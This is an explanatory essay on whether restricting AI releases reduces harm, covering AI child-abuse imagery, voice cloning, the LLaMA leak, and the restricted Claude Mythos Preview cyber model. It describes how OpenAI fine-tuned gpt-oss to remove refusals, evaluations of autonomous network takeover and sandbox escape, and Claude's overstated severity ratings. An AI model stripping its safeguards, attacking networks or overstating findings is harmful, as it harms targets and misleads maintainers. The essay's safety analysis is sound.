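The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material online, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal still images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. Most showed girls, and most of the children were aged seven to 13.

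The growth has been less steady than these totals suggest. In IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), the charity counted 3,440 AI videos in 2025 and described a rise of 26,362 per cent, which means that it had found only about 13 the year before. Separating videos from still images gives roughly these numbers:

| Period | AI still images | AI videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 (calculated) | About 13 (calculated) |
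| 2025 | Just over 4,500 | 3,440 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not in the latest figures |

Still images apparently became rarer in 2025, while videos became much more common. These are also only the images the charity's analysts found, so they can't show how many exist.

American figures look far more dramatic but are harder to interpret. US technology companies report suspected child abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of them contained information investigators could act on. As Stanford CIS recounts, Bloomberg had earlier established that Amazon was reporting known images of real victims, not AI-generated ones, and had found them while scanning training data for its own AI models.

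Of the remaining reports, about 7,000 concerned users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse images, and 30,000 concerned users who had tried to make them by uploading a file and typing instructions. Another 145,000 involved using AI on an existing abuse file without written instructions. More than 133,000 contained no explanation of how anyone had used AI.

NCMEC's count of victims is smaller but easier to interpret. The organisation knows of more than 275 children whom offenders, often people who knew them, directly victimised with AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025. In Britain, 420 children asked for help in the first half of 2026 with sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that not all of those images may have come from AI.

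None of these figures isolates the effect of Stable Diffusion, because newer open models are now available too and some offenders may use closed ones. But Stable Diffusion's release in 2022 gave people the tools and habits that later models built on, and Kapoor and colleagues had good reason to judge that open models pose a considerable marginal risk for this kind of abuse.

### Had the developers predicted this?

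OpenAI and Google had both named the general danger. According to *DALL·E 2*, a Year 2049 newsletter, OpenAI's document on the model's risks had separate headings for explicit content and for harassment, bullying and exploitation. At Google, Saharia and colleagues listed harassment and cited a law article about deepfakes. So this case does not fit well with the idea that developers usually warn of the wrong harm.

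Their lists were less useful for judging what mattered most, because they put sexual abuse alongside misinformation, bias, copyright and lost jobs. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that politicians and researchers in 2022 often concentrated on political fakes. The three thought that sexual fakes of real people were the more striking danger and the one that institutions were least ready for.

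OpenAI also designed its safeguards as if the danger would come from its own users. Casper and colleagues criticised the company for barely discussing imitators, even though others had already copied GPT-3. OpenAI did warn, in a passage preserved by the AI Incident Database, that a preview of DALL-E 2 "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". But the company's safeguards could not control a rival's model, and Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 had been a main inspiration for Stable Diffusion.

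Casper and colleagues therefore held OpenAI partly responsible. By demonstrating DALL-E 2 and publishing much of its method, OpenAI had shown investors and engineers that such a model was worth building. Casper and colleagues accepted that somebody would probably have built an open one eventually, but thought that a later arrival would have given lawmakers and safety researchers more time. The delay would have helped only if people used it. Britain has made it illegal to adapt an AI model to produce child abuse images, but only well after the tools were in wide use.

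The opposing case is that public demonstrations also warn people, and that open image models have many harmless uses in art, design and entertainment. Casper and colleagues doubted that these benefits could justify the harm to victims. The disagreement is hard to settle by adding up benefits and harms, because millions of users share the benefits while a relatively small group suffers most of the harm.

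### Cloned voices

Developers were also cautious about software that imitates a person's voice. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which needed only a two-second sample, but kept the model and its code private because of possible misuse. A year later Microsoft's researchers reported in *VALL-E 2* (2024) that their model had matched human speech on two standard tests. Microsoft kept the model as a research project. The paper suggested that such a model could speak for people who had lost their voices to illness, so withholding it also meant giving up a possible benefit.

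OpenAI withheld only part of what its Voice Engine model could do. The company had built the model in late 2022, and it could clone a voice from a 15-second sample, according to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). From November 2023, OpenAI used the model to sell six ready-made voices it had created with professional actors. It offered voice cloning only to a few trusted partners, starting in March 2024.

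OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that one aim of this hold was to encourage organisations to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. A bank could do that before cloning became common, but OpenAI did not control when cloning would become common. ElevenLabs, a start-up, had opened its own cloning service to the public in January 2023, and within days people were using it to fake recordings of celebrities. When OpenAI described its preview more than a year later, organisations that relied on voice checks already needed to replace them.

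Criminals and political operatives have used cloned voices. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in a primary election. Around the same time, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters faked colleagues' voices and faces.

Developers had correctly predicted these harms. But single cases don't show how common voice fraud is, and police complaints may not either, because a victim who believed a voice on the telephone may never learn whether it was synthetic. It is also unclear how much worse things would have been if Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had released their models too. Careful fraudsters already had a choice of tools, but a cheaper or better one might have attracted new fraudsters.

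### Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022, when the company was about a year old and had roughly 50 staff. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release the chatbot and to continue testing it internally. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment across the industry. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

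Amodei mainly feared that releasing Claude would start a race in which companies rushed out more powerful models before making them safe. He compared the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the AI version, a company that waits loses customers to one that doesn't, so both release early.

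The race began anyway, and Anthropic delayed it by at most about three months, the time between its decision and the launch of ChatGPT. Even that delay assumes that Claude would have caused a similar sensation, which is uncertain because it came from a little-known start-up. There is no sign that Anthropic's restraint led OpenAI to wait, and once ChatGPT was out, keeping Claude private could no longer prevent a race. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected waiting had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

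Perrigo estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but gave no calculation. In 2026 Amodei called it "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He has an interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice, and many people in AI safety took the delay as evidence of Anthropic's sincerity. But it is plausible that Anthropic lost an early lead, since Claude reached the public more than three months after ChatGPT, which became the best-known chatbot.

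Anthropic grew despite the loss, and by the middle of 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* later put the company's value at $183 billion and credited its reputation for safety with helping it to win business customers. That reputation may therefore have earned back some of the money Anthropic lost by waiting, though nobody can say how much, because the company also had good products.

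### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and limited access to researchers, who could apply for the weights under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the internet forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on ordinary laptops.

Meta's restriction on access failed without any rival releasing a model, because Meta had given copies of the weights to many people and only one of them had to pass the files on. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked the summer before, while Stability AI was still limiting them to approved researchers. Users of DALL-E 2 could not leak it, because OpenAI never gave them the model itself. Vetting users therefore offers much weaker protection when each of them gets a copy.

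In July 2023 Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for commercial use as well as research.

### gpt-oss: testing the worst case

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, saying it needed time for more safety tests. It released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, less than a month later, once it had finished the tests.

Developers often judge an open model by how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, point out that this tests only the published version, which an attacker can retrain. They therefore tried to do what a capable attacker would. They assumed this attacker was a skilled group with millions of dollars' worth of computing, able to retrain gpt-oss but not to build an equally good model from scratch.

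They first rewarded the model for obeying requests that OpenAI had trained it to refuse. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and also compared the biology version with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

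| Area | Effect of the hostile training | Comparison with o3 | Comparison with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Large improvement on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Worse on most of OpenAI's tests, and similar on outside ones | Generally slightly better |
| Hacking | Little or no improvement | Worse | Not tested |

Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. After reviewing the tests, an internal safety group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase what people could do with open models in biology,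 but not greatly. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, which it wanted to release. But it published its method and results so outsiders could look for mistakes, and the non-profit SecureBio helped run some of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues also listed ways they might have underestimated the danger. They had used fairly small sets of training material and simple tools, and a more inventive attacker might do better. But they had not given the rival open models the same hostile training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

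Rivals influenced OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss but did not force it. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already performed about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish, so delaying longer would have kept little from an attacker. Two of the Chinese models came out too late for SecureBio to test.

Wallace and colleagues wanted developers to consider a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk, because small increases can add up to a dangerous level. They warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

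## Did restricting Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 give defenders useful time?

OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 after its tests suggested that the model would add little to what attackers already had. Eight months later, Anthropic's tests suggested the opposite about Claude Mythos Preview, and the company gave the model only to chosen defenders. This probably gave useful time to companies with the staff to repair their own software. Volunteers who maintain free software have fixed only a small share of the thousands of bugs reported to them. The head start was also shorter than Anthropic had expected, at least on some tests, because OpenAI had a model with similar scores within about a month.

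### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026, after the company spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems. Anthropic had never taken this precaution before. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human guidance, and could often work out how to exploit them. Because this skill could help attackers as well as defenders, Anthropic decided to give defenders access to the model first.

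Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it wrote, so the programme could also win Anthropic paying customers.

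Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. Software makers had not yet fixed most of the flaws, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. For many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from a text. Once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that Anthropic did not make up the finding afterwards. In April, outsiders still had to take most of the claim on trust.

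Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous requests. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less capable model. It did not state how well they had to work before it would release those models of similar ability.

Partners used the model without such blocking because defenders sometimes have to write attack code to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse instead. Some people reportedly gained unauthorised access to the model, but Anthropic had not shared the weights, so it could cut off intruders, which Meta could not do after LLaMA's weights leaked.

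### Wider access, a withdrawal and a return

By the end of April, the White House had urged Anthropic not to broaden access to the model, citing national security, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Anthropic nevertheless expanded the programme in early June, as Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. It added 150 organisations, according to a report linked in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

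On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, a somewhat stronger successor. The same month it released Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

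The 2026 order took two products off the market for 19 days, whereas the encryption controls of the 1990s did not restrict domestic sales. From June onwards, both the government and the developers were deciding who could use the strongest models, so Anthropic's original decision can't fully explain what happened, good or bad, in the second half of the year.

Anthropic later widened access gradually. In August it began using Mythos 5 to scan customers' code, sharing the results but not giving customers direct use of the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). It also promised $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. On 6 October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of them, so a programme that began as a head start became part of a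 permanent system of restricted access.

### Could Mythos really attack a network?

The best outside evidence on the danger is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The evaluation used two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025.

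The second kind imitates an attack on a whole organisation. The Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

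The simulated network was an easy target because it had no staff watching for intruders and little of the security software a careful company would run, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once it had been given access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. In another outside test, reported in the system card, the model found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed-off computer meant to contain it.

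These limits only partly weaken Anthropic's claim, because many small organisations do run poorly defended networks. The Institute, which had no product to sell, found a large improvement over earlier models.

### Finding flaws and using them

Much of the argument over Mythos confused the skill of finding a flaw in software with that of working out how to use a known flaw in an attack. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the evidence for each skill separately.

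Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into a single index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and Epoch AI judged it a large advance in that skill.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations, and the number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. The increase may reflect Mythos's greater ability or simply more searching, since Anthropic had just offered these and other defenders up to $100 million worth of it. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

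Mozilla had already searched its Firefox browser for flaws with an earlier model, so its results allow a useful comparison. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150. This was more than ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). A longer or more expensive search may explain part of the increase. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers, but reported no entirely new kinds of flaw.

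The result for curl was much less impressive. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions, with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos report in May that listed five "confirmed" security flaws in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours' work, his team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a security flaw of low severity.

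Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for a dozen or more published security flaws, and he saw no sign that Mythos was significantly better. He accepted that it might do better on other software. The earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs from curl, which was among the most thoroughly checked programs even before that.

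Stenberg also relied on a single scan, which somebody else ran for him. It can't have found everything, because in October he announced a new version of curl that would repair 22 security flaws, one rated high, though some may have entered the code after May (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). His experience is good evidence that Mythos added little to a program that other AI tools had already searched, but most programs have had far less attention. He was also judging the model's skill at finding flaws, where Epoch AI thought its advantage was least certain.

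The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well, although it needed more instructions and supporting software from the user.

These results weaken the idea that only Mythos could find such flaws. But recognising a flaw is easier when someone already knows it is there, and a model that needs expert guidance is less useful to an unskilled attacker. A model that raises many false alarms also wastes its users' time. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in searching were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Because it was good at exploiting flaws, it could test whether suspected flaws were real.

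Epoch AI concluded that the danger from Claude Mythos Preview was more than hype. If everyone could use a model this capable, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

### A lead of one month or seven

In April Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Around the start of May, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on some of the shorter tasks. Axios concluded that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

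The comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had a stronger one, which the Institute tested soon afterwards. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives new results for both companies' models, and Epoch AI supplies GPT-5.5's result on Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack:

| Simulated attack | Early Mythos Preview | Partners' version | GPT-5.5 |
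|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Never completed | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to prove much, and luck alone could explain the difference between three and six. Epoch AI's index, which draws on many more tests, put the partners' version about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. If the earlier trend had continued, a leading model would have matched the partners' version around November 2026. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the seven-month figure is three to 13 months, which would put the date between July 2026 and May 2027.

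Anthropic's lower estimate of six months therefore looks reasonable for the model its partners used, while 18 months was always unlikely. In February the Institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length of tasks would grow about 14-fold in 18 months, so Mythos would have needed a very large lead to stay ahead for that long.

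A rival model's test scores also don't show what attackers could use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict guardrails and gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. Schneier stressed that the model was generally available, but the public version was an adequate substitute for Mythos only for attackers who could get around the guardrails. If the guardrails worked, OpenAI's release left most of the defenders' head start intact.

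Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were a more serious threat to defenders' head start. If Chinese developers stayed four to seven months behind American ones, attackers could have expected an open-weight model about as capable as Mythos between August and November 2026. It might have taken longer, since Mythos was unusually far ahead.

The partners had a little more time than the public dates suggest. Many had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it.

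### What the partners repaired

After a month, Anthropic's partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic's update did not give the total number of these flaws that the partners had repaired, but repairs appear to have sped up. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft warned that its monthly batches of patches would keep growing for some time. It fixed 118 flaws in May (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday May 2026*) and 570 in July (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*). Microsoft also uses its own AI tools, so Mythos may account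 for only part of this increase.

These companies could use the time well because they owned the code. Mozilla's engineers, for example, can fix a flaw in Firefox and send the repair to its users. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for businesses, customers used it to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Much of what defenders gained in 2026 may therefore have come from searching their code with AI at all, rather than from having a better model than the attackers.

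The announcement probably helped defenders too. Anthropic reported that Project Glasswing had prompted many organisations outside the programme to search their software for vulnerabilities with public models. Anthropic could have given the same warning without restricting the model, but the restriction made the warning harder to ignore.

### The queue of unrepaired flaws

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Its figures for 22 May show how slowly suspected flaws turned into repairs:

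| Stage | Flaws rated serious |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview suspected | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Proved to be real flaws | 1,587, or 90.6 per cent of those checked |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094, or 62.4 per cent of those checked |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking, so the 90.6 per cent figure did not rest mainly on Anthropic's judgement. The reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked, so not all of them are among the confirmed flaws. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

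Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90 days its policy allows for repairs, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and open-source maintainers were already overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

The first of these reasons no longer applied by August, when the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported before the May update. Many of those flaws were apparently still unpatched. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard reported 421. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information on which flaws attackers are using. He could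 not reconcile the two numbers, and Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches. Even the higher figure, which covers flaws of every severity, is smaller than the 530 serious flaws that had been reported to maintainers by May.

In November VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) brought the count up to date. The figures for May come from the dashboard, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the later ones from the ledger:

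| Date in 2026 | Suspected flaws of all severities | Reported, with no fix recorded | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,499 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 4,866 | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic's models found almost 12,000 more suspected flaws, but the ledger listed only 15 more repairs. VulnCheck called this a staggering failure.

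The ledger almost certainly understates the repairs. VulnCheck's search of public records found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic that had a CVE, an entry in the standard public catalogue of security flaws. Software makers usually publish one when a repair is ready. The ledger also covers Anthropic's scans of open-source projects but omits some of what its partners found. Mozilla alone repaired more flaws in one version of Firefox than the ledger lists as repaired for the whole programme. But a few hundred unrecorded repairs would not change the main finding, since thousands of reported flaws had no recorded fix.

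Another 1,654 entries in the ledger were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waited, the more likely someone else was to find the flaw first. In September he noted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. That was good for users of the software, but it also means that other people could find the same flaws, and some of them may have been attackers. However, duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, so some of the increase may come from Anthropic catching up on its records.

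Anthropic had explained the delay in October, a month before VulnCheck's latest criticism. It had checked only about 6,000 of about 29,000 suspected flaws by hand, and wrote that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them. It also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves.

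OSS Scanner removed Anthropic's bottleneck by passing the checking on to maintainers. Curl signed up and received 45 reports of security flaws on 5 November. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five as security flaws, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three described nothing wrong, and the last recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labelled bugs as security flaws far too readily. Curl had also recently become stricter about what it counts as a security flaw.

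The severity ratings in Anthropic's ledger have a similar problem. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Exaggerated ratings may lead volunteers who are short of time to repair the wrong flaw first. Curl's maintainers were so tired of security reports that they refused to take any in July.

Many of the vendors that met Project Zero's 90-day deadline were large companies, and Google's researchers did not send them thousands of reports in a few months. Mythos made finding flaws so easy that the defenders' progress depended mainly on how many people were available to repair them. Keeping the model from attackers could not increase that number. Anthropic's donations could help add people, but they came to only $4 million, compared with $100 million in credits for finding more flaws.

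Restricting the model also kept it from some people who might have used it well. Stenberg signed a contract for access in the spring and waited for weeks, but never got to use Mythos himself. Maintainers of less famous projects had to apply for access or rely on public models.

### Attacks since April

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws for which the first evidence of real attacks appeared in the first half of the year. Attackers had used 14, or 1.3 per cent, of the 1,061 flaws published in that period that researchers had found with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that this was about the same as the rate for all flaws. By November attackers had used two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic.

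VulnCheck presents the last figure as evidence against the story that Mythos was dangerous, but it counts flaws that defenders found and, in most cases, reported privately for repair. If Project Glasswing worked perfectly, attackers would use none of them. Anthropic feared the flaws attackers would find if they had the model, and a count of Anthropic's own discoveries can't measure that risk. The figures do show that publishing AI-found flaws has not so far led to an unusual number of attacks on them.

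Attackers were using AI in other ways. Recorded Future (2026), a company that studies cyberattacks, found that in the first half of the year AI mostly helped people carry out familiar kinds of attack, and fully automated attacks had not replaced these. That began to change in the autumn. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several industries had reported incidents in which attackers used automated hacking programs designed for testing a company's own defences.

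The NCSC attributed the rise largely to the easy availability of these programs, combined with cheap, capable open models or with resellers who illegally sold access to hosted ones. At least two of the programs, Artex and Cairn, had appeared that year and were free to download. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes how they searched the internet for exposed systems and quickly tried lists of weak passwords, among other simple methods. The agency stressed that attackers were exploiting poor security that organisations had tolerated for years, not new flaws or known but unpatched ones.

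An attacker doesn't need Mythos to try a list of common passwords, so keeping Mythos private could not have prevented these attacks. Project Glasswing's repairs could not have stopped many of them either, because patching a web browser doesn't protect a company with a weak password. The rise in attacks is therefore poor evidence that the restriction failed at its intended purpose. It does show that part of the danger from AI hacking came from cheap models and careless organisations, which Anthropic's programme for major software makers did little to address.

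The rise began about five months after the Mythos announcement, which is roughly how far the best Chinese models had been trailing American ones. This timing suggests that better open models may have helped the attackers, but the new hacking programs may have helped them too, since they would have made even older models more useful. Nobody can know what would have happened that autumn if Anthropic had put Mythos on general sale in April. The UK tests suggest that attackers would then have had a tool that could take over a weakly defended network in some of its attempts, and many networks were weakly defended.

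On 1 December, the NCSC warned more broadly in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading AI models had changed the risks for all organisations. By then, much of the time that open-source software had gained from Anthropic's restriction had gone into listing flaws that volunteers had yet to repair. Anthropic keeps the details of unrepaired flaws private where it can, but an attacker with a model as good as Mythos could search the same public code and find many of the flaws independently.

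## When does delay reduce harm?

Delay reduces harm when defenders use the time to protect themselves before attackers get the same capability some other way. It does little if attackers already have a substitute or if defenders have nothing they can repair. It can increase harm if it mainly keeps the technology from defenders. Economists worked out part of this reasoning for software flaws in the 2000s, and two papers in 2026 extended it to AI models such as Claude Mythos Preview.

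### Why software flaws get a deadline

An organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center, which often learns of a software flaw before the public does, has to decide how long to keep it secret. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treated this as an economic problem. They found that it is best to set a deadline that gives the vendor enough time to write a patch but still makes it start promptly, rather than to publish at once or never.

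Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, list three conditions for this arrangement to work:

- Attackers don't already know about the flaw.
- The vendor can patch it before attackers find it independently.
- Users can install the patch before attackers work out the flaw from it.

AI makes all three conditions harder to meet. Many people can now search for the same flaw with little effort, and attackers can turn a patch into a working attack within hours, which used to take days or weeks.

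Users also have to decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models this choice and shows that disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for new flaws. If searching is hard, a published update reveals a flaw they might never have found. Easy AI searches therefore remove one reason for keeping flaws secret and shorten how long secrecy is useful.

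### Why some misuse of AI is harder to fix

OpenAI borrowed the idea of responsible disclosure from computer security when it withheld GPT-2, and some of its critics borrowed their arguments from the same field. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that the comparison could mislead. They set out what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more:

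| Factor | Question about attackers | Question about defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Other sources | Would they get the knowledge anyway? | Would they get it anyway, or already know of the danger? |
| Ability | Could they understand and apply it? | Could they understand and apply it? |
| Effort | | How many more people would work on a solution? |
| Solution | | Does an effective one exist? |
| Spread | | How hard is it to get everyone to adopt it? |

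Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what the developer publishes. A paper with a new idea mainly helps people who could almost have thought of it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and a model's weights help those who can't afford to train their own.

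The factors that concern solutions explain why software is a special case. A vendor can often write a patch in weeks and send it to users over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. For nuclear weapons there is hardly any remedy. The design of a uranium enrichment machine is very useful for making a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

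Many misuses of AI exploit social habits that no vendor can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing mainly about programs that imitate people. A model like Mythos is closer to the software case because vendors can repair the flaws it finds.

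Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that a rival will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set a norm, but how much a single developer achieves by withholding a technology depends on what its rivals actually do.

### Who has to wait longer?

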